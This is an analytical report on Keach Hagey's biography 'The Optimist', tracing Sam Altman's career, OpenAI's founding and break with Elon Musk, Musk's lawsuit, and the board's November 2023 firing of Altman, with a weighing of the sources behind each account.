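# Keach Hagey's "The Optimist": The Book on Sam Altman and OpenAI, Its Sources and Its Rivals

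## How Hagey reported the book and how it portrays Altman before OpenAI

*The Optimist* is Keach Hagey's biography of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. W. W. Norton published it on 20 May 2025. It has 368 pages, with a prologue, 17 chapters and an epilogue, and follows Altman from his family background to about the end of 2024. In late March 2025, the Wall Street Journal, where Hagey is a reporter, printed the part about Altman's dismissal (the Journal extract). Wired printed another part, about the investor Peter Thiel, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI laboratory DeepMind (the Wired extract).

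Most readers know Altman for his dismissal from OpenAI. The company's directors removed him on a video call on 17 November 2023. Within five days he had his job back, and most of the directors who had voted against him had lost their seats. This report refers to the episode as "the firing", though OpenAI staff call it "the Blip". To follow Hagey's account of the firing and of the company, readers need to know how a handful of unpaid directors got the power to remove him.

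### OpenAI and its board

Altman, Elon Musk and a group of AI researchers set up OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. Its stated aim is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the benefit of everyone. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Fortune (2023) described the new laboratory as a deliberate contrast with Google and DeepMind, which Google owned.

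Training large AI models cost more than OpenAI's donors were giving, and a nonprofit has no shares to sell. In 2019 OpenAI therefore created a capped-profit subsidiary that could take investment but limited what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board, not the investors, controlled the subsidiary. The board could dismiss the subsidiary's chief executive, and its duty was to the mission, ahead of anyone's returns.

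Microsoft became OpenAI's largest investor, committing $1 billion in 2019 and far more in January 2023. Fortune, whose reporters had seen documents about the 2023 deal, wrote that Altman's team would in effect hand control of OpenAI to Microsoft until OpenAI had made enough money to repay it. The word "control" fits Microsoft's claim on the profits but is misleading about governance, since Microsoft had no seat on the nonprofit board and no vote on who ran OpenAI.

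Microsoft's access to the technology, a right worth billions of dollars, would also end when OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI. Hagey discussed that clause on a podcast from the broadcaster TWiT. According to TWiT's *The Optimist's Gambit*, a summary of the conversation that software drafted and people edited, she said the company was increasingly open about AGI being "barely definable".

The Star's *OpenAI’s Altman ouster was result of drawn-out tensions* (2023) lists the six members the board had by the autumn of 2023. Three worked at the company: Altman; Greg Brockman, a co-founder and its president; and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and its chief scientist. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an academic who studies AI policy; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Sutskever sided with the outsiders, making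 four votes out of six. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was not a director, but she and Sutskever brought the board evidence about Altman's behaviour, and she briefly replaced Altman as chief executive.

Nearly every account of this board mentions effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by using evidence and reasoning. Toner and McCauley both had ties to it. Part of the movement gives priority to preventing human extinction, including by AI. The Washington Free Beacon's *Sam Altman Has Some Unfinished Business* notes that Hagey introduces the fear of extinction early, through Yudkowsky, who wrote in Time in 2023 that a superhumanly intelligent AI would most likely kill everyone on Earth. It is disputed how much these ideas contributed to the firing, and Hagey gives at least as much weight to a long struggle over who should sit on the board.

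### Hagey's sources

Hagey covered business and media before she wrote about OpenAI. She has two degrees in English literature from Stanford and worked at the Village Voice, CBS News, The National in Abu Dhabi and Politico before joining the Journal. According to the notes to her interview on the podcast Keen On America, at the Journal she was on the team behind the Facebook Files, a prize-winning series on the social network's internal research, and investigated Google's advertising business. She also led the paper's coverage of the power struggle inside Viacom. Her first book, *The King of Content* (2018), is about the media owner Sumner Redstone and the battle for control of Viacom and CBS. This work was good preparation for writing about OpenAI, where the power to appoint and remove directors is also central to the story.

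*The Optimist* grew out of a profile, "The Contradictions of Sam Altman, AI Crusader," that Hagey and her colleague Berber Jin published in the Journal in the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. Hagey was therefore already reporting on Altman before he was fired that November. This matters for the book's earlier chapters because the people she interviewed before then didn't know about the firing when they described him.

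Publicity for the book usually cites more than 250 interviews, although Norton's British page says "more than two hundred". The figure counts conversations, so someone who spoke to Hagey five times may account for five of them. Norton doesn't publish the number of people interviewed or the share who spoke anonymously. Its longer description of the book lists Altman's family, friends, teachers, mentors, co-founders, colleagues, investors and the companies in which he had invested as sources. Hagey's hours with Altman himself are additional.

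Many of those people know Altman from school, his first company or his years as an investor, and could tell her little about OpenAI's boardroom. She had a smaller pool of sources for the firing. Noor Al-Sibai, in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*, reported that the Journal extract rests on dozens of interviews with insiders. Insiders had reasons to stay anonymous. The Star reported that employees approached directors warily in 2023 because they were scared, and staff also stood to make a great deal of money from OpenAI shares. Readers cannot judge what unnamed sources stood to gain, which is a weakness in the part of the book that has attracted the most attention.

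Documents partly offset the weaknesses of recollection. The library catalogue entry for *The Optimist* lists bibliographical references and an index, so readers can trace what Hagey took from published work. Emails between OpenAI's founders from its early years were also available. Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, and both sides made such emails public during the dispute, months before Hagey finished the book. An email from 2017 is better evidence of what its author wanted at the time than a recollection seven years later, though each side in a lawsuit picks the emails that suit it.

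### Altman's objections and his cooperation

Hagey expected to write the book without Altman's help. Altman objected to the project, and they negotiated. He then sat for several long interviews and told her he would not read the book.

Altman had two objections to the book, both of which Hagey prints. He disliked "the warping of history that comes when one person gets imputed onto a company", and thought that putting a single person at the centre was unfair to the other people who had done exceptional work. He also said he was superstitious about celebrating too soon, and he judged a biography to be "a decade or two premature".

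Hagey replied that AI is a moral project. The people building AGI ask the public to accept large risks in return for large benefits, and to trust them with the decisions. The character of the person making those promises is therefore a fair subject, and waiting twenty years to examine it would defeat the purpose. This answers Altman's objection about timing well. It is a weaker answer to his objection about focus, because a biography organises events around one life, and work that Sutskever or Brockman led will tend to appear as something that happened to Altman. Still, the firing weakened that second objection. Almost the whole staff threatened to leave unless Altman returned, which showed that the company depended on one man to a degree its founders had tried to prevent.

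Because Altman cooperated, Hagey could put accusations to him and print his answers. Relatives and old friends also talk more readily to a biographer whom the subject has agreed to see. Altman's answers were not always informative, though even his evasions are useful to have on record. Publishers Weekly's review of *The Optimist* notes that he "mostly equivocated" when Hagey asked about the AI "arms race", which OpenAI had set out to avoid but appeared to have brought on by turning to profit.

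Access also carries a risk, because a subject who talks for hours can shape how a writer describes him, even if he never asks to see a page. Hagey told the TWiT hosts that Altman "is so much fun to talk to" and has a fascinating mind, and she came across as liking him. The risk is greater than usual here because Hagey concludes that Altman tends to tell people what they want to hear, and he may have done the same with her. Her best protection is that many of her other interviews were with people who had fallen out with him or had worked under him and complained. Those interviews supply much of what is interesting in the earlier chapters.

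### The portrait: a salesman who avoids conflict

Hagey's central claim is that Altman is above all a salesman and a fundraiser. He can program, but he did not build OpenAI's models. Kirkus Reviews describes the Altman of *The Optimist* as "a promoter, an evangelist", and repeats a remark by Paul Graham, the investor who was Altman's first important patron, that if you dropped Altman on an island of cannibals and came back later, he would be king. In podcast interviews, Hagey called Altman a "fantastic salesman" whose "true superpower is as a fundraiser". According to Keen On America's notes, his persuasiveness brought both investors and researchers to OpenAI.

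Others had reached the same view before the book came out. Gulf News' *Sam Altman's polarizing past hints at OpenAI board's reason for firing him*, published in the days after the firing, called him "an unparalleled fundraiser" and "a consummate negotiator", and said the same qualities had won him both champions and enemies. OpenAI's fundraising also supports that view. The company raised billions of dollars while capping investors' returns and giving them no vote on its leadership, terms that most investors would refuse from most founders.

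The more contentious half of Hagey's portrait concerns how Altman persuades people. She describes him as disliking confrontation and avoiding it by telling each person what they want to hear, which works only until those people compare notes. Two executives who want the same job, or two colleagues who disagree about delaying a product, can each leave a private talk with Altman believing that he agrees with them. When the dispute resurfaces, it is worse because it is now also about his honesty. A broad definition can hide disagreement in a similar way. Hagey recalled on the TWiT podcast that Altman once defined AI safety as a world in which things are better with AI than they would have been without it. A cautious researcher and an impatient product manager could both accept that definition and still disagree about every launch.

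OpenAI's directors took a harsher view of the same habit of giving contradictory assurances. According to the Keen On America notes, they believed they had seen "a pattern of deliberate deception". The two readings differ on whether Altman meant the assurances to serve a plan, though he might have said the same things to the same people either way. The best evidence of his intent would be what he gained by the assurances and whether he corrected them when he had the chance. Hagey leans towards the milder reading of his temperament but reports a good deal of material that fits the harsher one, so a reader can accept her facts and still disagree with her interpretation of his character.

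Hagey traces Altman's optimism to his father, Jerry, who worked in housing finance, combining public money and private capital to build homes that neither would have paid for alone. She argues that Altman took from this a belief that well-designed public-private deals can make private investors serve a public purpose. Kirkus Reviews quotes a passage in which she lists affordable housing among his "pet projects and obsessions", next to AI and a universal basic income. OpenAI's capped-profit company is a deal of the same kind. The likeness is suggestive, but it is weak evidence of his father's influence, since the need for money would have pushed OpenAI towards some such arrangement whoever ran it.

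### Loopt and Y Combinator

Readers can test this portrait against the accounts of people who worked with Altman before OpenAI, beginning with the staff of Loopt, the company he started in 2005 as a Stanford undergraduate. Its product showed people on their phones where their friends were. An early backer was Y Combinator, which Graham had just founded with Jessica Livingston and others to invest small sums in very young companies. Loopt never found a large audience, and in 2012 its owners sold it "for parts," a phrase Publishers Weekly quotes.

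In 2009 a group of senior Loopt employees asked the company's board to replace Altman as chief executive. The board refused, and he stayed until the sale. The Wall Street Journal reported on the revolt before the book came out. In its account, the staff went to the board twice, complaining that the company was in chaos and that Altman was busy with side projects.

Former colleagues who described all this after November 2023 knew what OpenAI's directors had said about Altman, and that may have sharpened their memories of old grievances. But a hint of the revolt had reached the press by 2014, so hindsight can't fully explain their accounts. The board's refusal doesn't settle whether the complaints had merit. Its members may have looked into them and found little, or the investors may have backed Altman personally and believed the company couldn't survive without him.

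Altman was also accused that year of helping former colleagues illegally reverse-engineer a competitor's code, which he denies. Publishers Weekly's one-sentence summary of the episode gives this as the reason he nearly lost his job, whereas the Journal's version is about how he ran the company. Several senior people took complaints about his management to the board, which is fairly strong evidence of how he managed, but for the accusation of unlawful conduct over the code, readers have only an allegation and a denial.

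Graham thought highly enough of Altman to make him president of Y Combinator in 2014. The job put Altman at the centre of Silicon Valley, with a say in which young companies got money and introductions. He held it until 2019, while OpenAI took more and more of his time. The public at first understood that he had stepped down to concentrate on OpenAI. Then, in the week OpenAI's board fired him, the Washington Post reported that Graham had removed him from Y Combinator. Al-Sibai repeated the story in *This Apparently Wasn’t the First Time Sam Altman Was Dramatically Fired*, using the word "fired".

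Graham says "fired" is the wrong word because Altman agreed at once, and that if anyone dismissed him, it was Graham's wife, Livingston. In a later public statement, Graham added that they had asked Altman to choose between running Y Combinator and working full-time on OpenAI, and would have been content with either. According to press accounts based on other people at the firm, however, longtime partners resented Altman's absences and had begun to lose faith in his leadership, and the firm's leaders asked him to resign.

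All the accounts agree that the firm's leaders raised the matter, that OpenAI was the cause, and that Altman left without a fight. It is unclear whether he could have stayed. Graham is the best-placed witness on that, but he is also Altman's friend and admirer and has his own reputation to protect. The partners who had lost faith in Altman mostly spoke anonymously. "Fired" is too strong a word for this evidence, but the original story that Altman simply moved on to his next venture left out that his colleagues had asked him to go.

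## OpenAI's founding and the break with Musk, 2005 to 2019

OpenAI, the project over which Altman lost his job at Y Combinator, began as a response to Google. Hagey starts its history ten years before its founding, with a series of introductions that ends with Altman taking AI seriously. Wired published an extract that covers much of this, and wrote in the headline that Peter Thiel's relationship with Eliezer Yudkowsky "launched the AI revolution".

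### From Yudkowsky to Altman

Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, met Yudkowsky in 2005. Yudkowsky ran the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit concerned with AI that would far exceed human intelligence. He had once expected such AI to be good by default but had come to fear that it would wipe out humanity unless its builders gave it human values. Thiel funded the institute and helped make its conference, the Singularity Summit, a meeting place for futurists, researchers and donors.

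At the 2010 summit, Yudkowsky introduced Thiel to Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who were founding DeepMind to build AGI and worried openly about its dangers. Thiel invested $2.25 million and later helped interest Elon Musk, who also invested. DeepMind's software learned to play Atari video games, and Google bought the company in 2014 for a reported $650 million. According to the chapter summary *The Optimist, by Keach Hagey*, on Pedro Doria's wiki, Altman talked with Thiel about DeepMind's progress. Altman then wrote on his blog in February 2014 that AI might become the most important technological development of all.

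Cade Metz, a New York Times reporter, had already described the DeepMind founders' approach to Thiel in *Genius Makers*, his 2021 history of AI. Hagey's main addition is the last link, from Thiel to Altman. It is also the hardest to check, because it depends on what the people involved chose to tell her about private conversations. Altman had other reasons to notice AI in early 2014, when Google's purchase of DeepMind was in the news.

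Altman has endorsed much of the chain. In a Twitter post in February 2023, he wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed up AGI, had helped DeepMind get funded, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. He added that Yudkowsky might someday deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it. The compliment was barbed, since Yudkowsky had spent years warning people about the work Altman credited him with speeding up. Henry Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, says Altman "thinks [Yudkowsky] deserves a Nobel Prize", which is firmer than what Altman wrote.

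Even so, the headline is overstated. Modern AI took off because neural networks, programs that learn from examples, began to work well once researchers trained them on fast graphics chips. Ilya Sutskever and others in Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto produced a decisive result in 2012, and their work owed nothing to Thiel or Yudkowsky. Thiel and Yudkowsky's relationship helped DeepMind, then an unfashionable company, find its first large investor. It also spread the idea that AGI was possible and dangerous among people rich enough to act on it, which explains why a few of them were so alarmed when Google bought DeepMind.

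### A Manhattan Project for AI

Musk, who was among those alarmed about AI, attended a conference on its risks in Puerto Rico in January 2015 and gave $10 million for safety research. Altman wasn't there, but the next month he published essays in which he called superhuman machine intelligence a grave threat and argued for regulation. The two men were meeting regularly for dinner and talking about Google's lead and how slowly governments were likely to move.

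On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote in an email that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first." Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the email, in which he suggested that Y Combinator start "a Manhattan Project for AI". A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, while the people working on it would get "startup-like compensation". The first written plan already had a tension between those two aims, four years before the capped-profit company.

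The Decoder's *A 2015 email from Sam Altman to Elon Musk* describes a second email that year, in which Altman gave details of the plan. He proposed a small elite team, a five-person governing group that included himself and Musk, and a way of paying people that would avoid conflicts of interest. Musk agreed to all of it.

At the trial in 2026 Musk gave himself a larger part. The Decoder quotes him as testifying, "I came up with the idea, the name, recruited the key people." He traced the idea to an argument with Google's co-founder Larry Page. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* reports his testimony that he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. By his account, Page replied that this would be fine so long as the AI survived, and called him a "speciesist" for caring more about people. This is compatible with Hagey's chain of events, since both lead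 to a fear of Google, and the quarrel with Page may well have been what moved Musk. His claim to the whole idea is weaker, because the May email shows Altman proposing the project to him, though nobody can now establish who first raised it over dinner. Hagey does credit Musk with helping to choose the name.

Hagey credits other people with most of the recruiting. Altman brought researchers together with Musk and Greg Brockman for dinner at the Rosewood, a hotel near Silicon Valley's venture capital firms. They asked whether it was already too late to build a laboratory that could compete with Google. Nobody could show that it was, and Brockman, who had been an early leader of the payments company Stripe, offered to help build one. Sutskever, by then at Google, gave the project scientific standing. He nearly stayed at Google after it made him an enormous counter-offer, but Hagey writes that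 a personal appeal from Brockman won him over. Musk testified that he had recruited Sutskever himself and that Page never spoke to him again. Brockman and Musk may both have pressed Sutskever to join.

OpenAI couldn't outbid Google for researchers, so its nonprofit status helped it recruit. Many of the people it wanted feared what a purely commercial owner would do with AGI, and Brockman could offer them a laboratory that had no such owner. Hagey also includes less idealistic views of the choice. Michael Moritz of the venture firm Sequoia thought a nonprofit was alien to Altman's nature. Paul Graham suggested that the choice was partly practical, since Altman was still running Y Combinator and could hardly start a company of his own on the side.

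Musk had doubts too. In November 2015 Altman sent him a plan for a Delaware nonprofit whose bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. Musk replied that the structure "doesn't seem optimal" and that an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it would probably be better. OpenAI published the exchange in December 2024 as proof that Musk questioned the nonprofit from the start (OpenAI, 2024). He did question it, but the objection he spelled out was about pay. Staff were to get Y Combinator stock as well as a nonprofit salary, which he thought would muddle their incentives.

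The founders announced OpenAI the next month with $1 billion in pledges. OpenAI (2024) later wrote that Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk told them they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" and promised to "cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide". By OpenAI's count, the nonprofit received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else, or about $135 million in total. Musk put his own contribution at $38 million in testimony reported in Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. In fairness to Musk, OpenAI had said in its launch announcement that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the money in its first few years. Still, the researchers who joined in 2015 were relying on a backer who gave far less than he had promised.

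### Computing, equity and control

The laboratory spent its first months in Brockman's apartment without a settled research plan. The team tried to train software to use a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen and moving a mouse, but this ambitious project failed. They made progress with a narrower project, a program that played the video game Dota 2. The program improved as the team gave it more computing power.

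In June 2017 Sutskever told Musk that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. A month later he said OpenAI needed to go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, at a cost of up to $12 million for the hardware and $5–6 million in running costs over the next year. Spending would then have to rise exponentially, though he thought AGI could "ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware."

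Donors could have met the first of those sums. The argument for a for-profit company rested on the last one, and on the belief that OpenAI had to secure billions before Google's lead became permanent. In his private notes that November, Brockman wrote that OpenAI needed at most $150 million for 2018 and that more money would not, for the moment, make it move faster. The founders therefore had some time, and their fight in 2017 was over who would own and run an organisation that might one day build AGI.

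Musk wanted a change at least as much as the others did. After a meeting in July, Brockman recorded him as saying that a nonprofit had been the right choice early on but "may not be the right one now." When the Dota program beat top human players in one-on-one matches in August, Musk wrote that it was time for OpenAI's next step and called the victory "the triggering event." Six weeks of negotiation followed. Shivon Zilis, his go-between with OpenAI, told Brockman that Musk seemed fixed on holding 50–60% of the shares. Musk also wanted to be chief executive.

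Musk's proposal for the board was more complicated than OpenAI's later statement that he demanded "absolute control". He would appoint four directors, and the ordinary shareholders would elect three, who would be Brockman, Sutskever and Altman. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly", as the board grew to 12 or perhaps 16 people and his share of the votes fell to a quarter. But adding a director would require the agreement of all but one of the existing directors, so Musk's four appointees could have blocked every newcomer and preserved his majority.

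On 15 September Musk's wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, to serve as the new OpenAI. Five days later Brockman and Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts". They warned that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", when OpenAI was meant to avoid an AGI dictatorship. They also told Altman that they couldn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and that his stated reasons kept changing. They asked him whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it fitted with his political goals.

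Musk answered nine minutes later that he'd had enough. He told them to either do something on their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding it until they made a firm commitment to stay. Altman replied, "I remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Zilis then passed on what Musk meant by commitment: two more board seats, a promise from Brockman and Sutskever not to quit for a time, and an agreement not to poach staff. They never accepted. Brockman's journal from 6 November, which Musk's lawyers obtained for the lawsuit, shows them considering these terms. "The true answer is that we want him out," Brockman wrote. If they turned OpenAI into a for-profit, Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him". He also thought it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him" by converting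 it without Musk, and called that "pretty morally bankrupt". The journal is the most damaging evidence about OpenAI's side of the split, but Hagey finished her book before this material came out.

OpenAI says Musk's filing took these lines from a longer argument Brockman was having with himself. The journal partly supports this. Brockman refuses to say they are committed to the nonprofit because that might turn out to be a lie, and he records in the same entry that Sutskever felt they shouldn't push Musk out. Musk's lawyers also shortened a statement by Musk. Their filing quotes his wish for OpenAI to stay an "essentially philanthropic endeavor", but in the notes of the call he goes on to say that it should become a "B-corp or C-corp or something", meaning some kind of company. The fuller text helps OpenAI less with Brockman's worry about honesty. He expected that a later conversion would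 give Musk a fair grievance, and he wrote this sixteen months before OpenAI set up its for-profit arm.

### Tesla, and the capped-profit company

Musk next turned to Tesla, his car company. In early 2017 he had asked OpenAI for help with Tesla's self-driving software, and he later hired Andrej Karpathy, one of the researchers he had borrowed. On 31 January 2018 he wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google." In its December 2024 timeline, OpenAI summarizes his message that month as saying that failure was certain "unless we merged into Tesla". But in the email printed underneath, Musk names two possible paths, a major expansion of OpenAI and a major expansion of Tesla's own AI work, and says that perhaps both could happen at once. Within days he was more definite, forwarding a suggestion that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow" and calling it exactly right.

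The staff didn't want to work at Tesla, and Musk left the board in February 2018. At a farewell meeting, he told employees to pursue the billions they thought they could raise, though he expected them to fail. In December, nine days after Altman told him about a possible deal to move OpenAI's computing to Microsoft, Musk said OpenAI had a 0% chance of staying relevant without a dramatic change and needed "billions per year immediately or forget it."

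In March 2019 OpenAI announced its capped-profit company. It had sent Musk the announcement in advance, and by OpenAI's account he asked only that it make clear he had no financial interest in the company. Microsoft first invested later that year. OpenAI says it offered Musk shares several times and that he declined. In late 2022, as Microsoft prepared to invest another $10 billion, Musk complained to Altman, who texted back, "I agree this feels bad," and offered him equity again.

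### The lawsuit, and whether Altman "outfoxed his patron"

Musk sued in February 2024, and the case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. He wanted up to $134 billion in damages, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and the reversal of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring as a public benefit corporation. He argued that he had given money to a charity and its managers had turned it into a business for their own benefit. Quartz (2026) reported that he would have accepted a small for-profit subsidiary, "as long as the tail didn't wag the dog." OpenAI's lawyers answered that his donations came without conditions and that he had known for years about the plans for a for-profit arm. Its lead counsel, William Savitt, said Musk's attitude had changed, according to Courthouse News.

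On 18 May the jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed his claims. Fortune (2026) quotes her as saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding and that she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal. He is right that the jury never ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose, since The Decoder notes that the verdict form shows answers only to the questions about time limits. But those limits generally depend on when a claimant knew, or should have known, what had happened, so the verdict fits OpenAI's argument that Musk had long known about its plans.

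Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, reads Hagey's chapters on these years as showing that Altman "outfoxed his patron". "Patron" is a fair description of Musk in 2017. In Brockman's notes from November of that year, Musk complains that he has supplied 70% of the cash. Altman also ended up with the job both men had wanted, and ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* attributes this to the 2017 power struggle.

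The emails give less support to the idea that Altman won by cunning. Brockman and Sutskever raised the decisive objection to Musk, in a message that also questioned Altman's motives. Musk ended the talks himself and then turned down the chance to stay on as an investor. In the November notes, Altman says he would prefer to keep Musk involved and doesn't want to "go to war".

The best evidence for Wu's view is Altman's one-line reply in September, in which he told Musk what he wanted to hear while Musk was threatening to stop funding OpenAI. Less than seven weeks later, Altman told Brockman and Sutskever that if they wouldn't be happy with the nonprofit, "let's figure out the b-corp." He may have changed his mind, or he may have had no strong view and agreed with whoever he needed to keep. The second explanation matches Hagey's portrait of him and would explain why Musk felt deceived. But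 Musk had himself proposed a for-profit company that same autumn, and he lost OpenAI mainly because he would not join one he didn't control.

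## The firing of November 2023: Hagey's account and the later evidence

Hagey's account of the firing starts with another fight over board seats. At the start of 2023 the nonprofit board had nine members. Three left within months, for different reasons. They were Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist who co-founded LinkedIn; Will Hurd, a former congressman; and Shivon Zilis, once Musk's go-between. The outside directors wanted a specialist in AI safety among the replacements, while Altman and Brockman preferred their own candidates. Neither side gave way, and the seats stayed empty.

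The deadlock left Altman vulnerable. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #12*, a newsletter that goes through the Journal extract point by point, counts five of the original nine directors as loyal to Altman, not including Sutskever. After three of the five left, only Altman and Brockman were certain to support him on the six-person board. Mowshowitz thinks it was spectacularly incompetent of Altman to let three allies go without replacing them, and doubts his reputation as a master of corporate politics.

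### What the directors learned

The outside directors were also discovering how little Altman told them. He hadn't warned them that OpenAI was about to release ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner made this public before Hagey did, in an interview that Hetzner covered in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (2024). At the 2026 trial, she said she had learned of the release from screenshots on Twitter. According to Robertson and Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge, she wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed.

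Two complaints concerned the joint safety board, the OpenAI and Microsoft body that approved risky releases. Altman told the directors that it had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, the company's most advanced model. Toner asked for proof and found that it had approved only one. Microsoft had also tested GPT-4 on users in India without the joint safety board's approval, and Altman hadn't told the directors. When the New York Times asked about the breach in 2024, Microsoft at first denied it, then confirmed it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes the India test as one of the red flags that led to the firing.

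The directors then learned that Altman personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund. He said the arrangement was temporary and for tax reasons, and he gave up ownership in 2024. The directors had been treating him as a chief executive with no financial stake in OpenAI's affairs. Even if he made nothing from the fund, they needed to know he owned it to judge his conflicts of interest.

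Murati's complaints were about management. Brockman reported to her, but when they disagreed he went directly to Altman. After she raised this with Altman, he brought the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings until she said she wouldn't take her feedback to the board. Sutskever's grievance was that Altman had led him and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, each to believe he would direct OpenAI's research. The company lost months of work because of the confusion.

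The allegation Hagey treats as most serious concerns Toner's seat on the board. In October 2023 Toner published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with that of Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff. Altman told Sutskever that McCauley had said Toner should leave the board over it, but McCauley had not said that. A person familiar with Altman's view told the New Yorker in December 2023 that Altman had been "ham-fisted" in trying to remove a director but hadn't tried to manipulate the board. Sutskever thought the paper close to "obviously inappropriate" and at one point supported removing Toner, so Altman could have made an honest case for removing her.

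By then Sutskever was compiling files for the outside directors. The files contained dozens of examples of alleged lies and other bad conduct, mostly backed by screenshots from Murati's messages. In one example, Altman told Murati that OpenAI's legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo, a faster version of the model, didn't need to go before the joint safety board. The company's top lawyer, Jason Kwon, denied having said so.

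### Five days in November

Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever signed the document dismissing Altman on 16 November and told him the next day. In *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, Field calls the public announcement "strikingly vague". It accused Altman of not being "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no examples.

The main news in the Journal extract was Hagey's explanation for the board's silence. Much of the evidence had come from Murati, and the directors didn't want to expose her. Readers already knew that she had criticised Altman and that the board had reportedly relied partly on her criticism, which Fortune (2024) had repeated from a New York Times report. Hagey showed how much of the case against Altman rested on material Murati had supplied, and that the directors were counting on her support when they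 made her interim chief executive. But protecting a source doesn't fully explain the silence because, as Mowshowitz points out, it gave the directors no reason to keep Murati herself uninformed when they offered her the job.

The directors explained their decision to Murati within a few days. Early on Monday 20 November she texted Altman that they had "walked me through all the reasons" he couldn't be chief executive. By then she had turned against the decision and hoped that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, could help undo it. Toner testified that Murati had wanted the board to legitimise the dismissal before she would stay on as interim chief, and didn't realize that her own support would have legitimised it.

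Altman and Brockman had meanwhile been lobbying the staff. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported McCauley's testimony that the directors heard the two were calling employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup". Employees also stood to lose money, because OpenAI was about to let them sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the firing threatened the sale. Nadella then offered to hire every OpenAI employee to work under Altman at Microsoft, so they could threaten to leave without risking unemployment. More than 750 signed a letter saying they might leave unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. Murati's name came first. Sutskever also signed, and later said he did it to keep OpenAI from being destroyed.

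The directors had replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, but couldn't hold the company together and had to take Altman back. Altman later testified that one of his conditions for returning was a new board that was "stable" and "would work with me". Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, a software executive, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary.

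Taylor and Summers oversaw a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the reviewers found that the old directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the company's finances. OpenAI has treated the review as clearing Altman, but the summary doesn't go that far, since a board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts even when nothing obliges it to. OpenAI didn't publish the full findings, so outsiders can't see what the reviewers concluded about each allegation.

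### Whether fear of AI caused the firing

*The Optimist* opens with Peter Thiel and Altman at dinner in November 2023. Thiel warns Altman that effective altruists and followers of Yudkowsky have won half the company over, and that "the safety people" will destroy it. The board fires Altman soon afterwards. Hagey concludes that the directors acted mainly because they couldn't trust what Altman told them and couldn't control him.

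Mowshowitz calls the extract the best-researched account of the firing but objects strongly to this opening, which the book also uses. He accepts that Thiel said these things but argues that Thiel was wrong, that Altman's allies used the same story to discredit the board, and that many readers will stop before Hagey explains what actually happened. He has a stake in the argument because he shares the fear that AI may kill everyone and thinks people use effective altruism's bad reputation against anyone with that fear.

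Mowshowitz's criticism of the scene's placement is fair. Because the firing comes so soon after the warning, Thiel seems to have predicted it, and a newspaper reader who stops after a few paragraphs will take away Thiel's theory and not Hagey's. But Mowshowitz goes too far when he calls the story irrelevant. He suggests that Altman's fear of the people Thiel warned him about led him to mislead the board and move against Toner. If so, the warning is evidence about Altman's state of mind, and Hagey had a good reason to include it.

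The directors' concern with honesty was also inseparable from their concern with safety. They cared so much about Altman's candour partly because of what they thought he was building. Three of their complaints were about the joint safety board. McCauley testified that she had growing doubts about the board's oversight at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that Sutskever told the court Altman's behaviour didn't help with "any grand goal", and that he counted building safe AGI as one. Murati texted Altman that the directors didn't want his "hand on agi".

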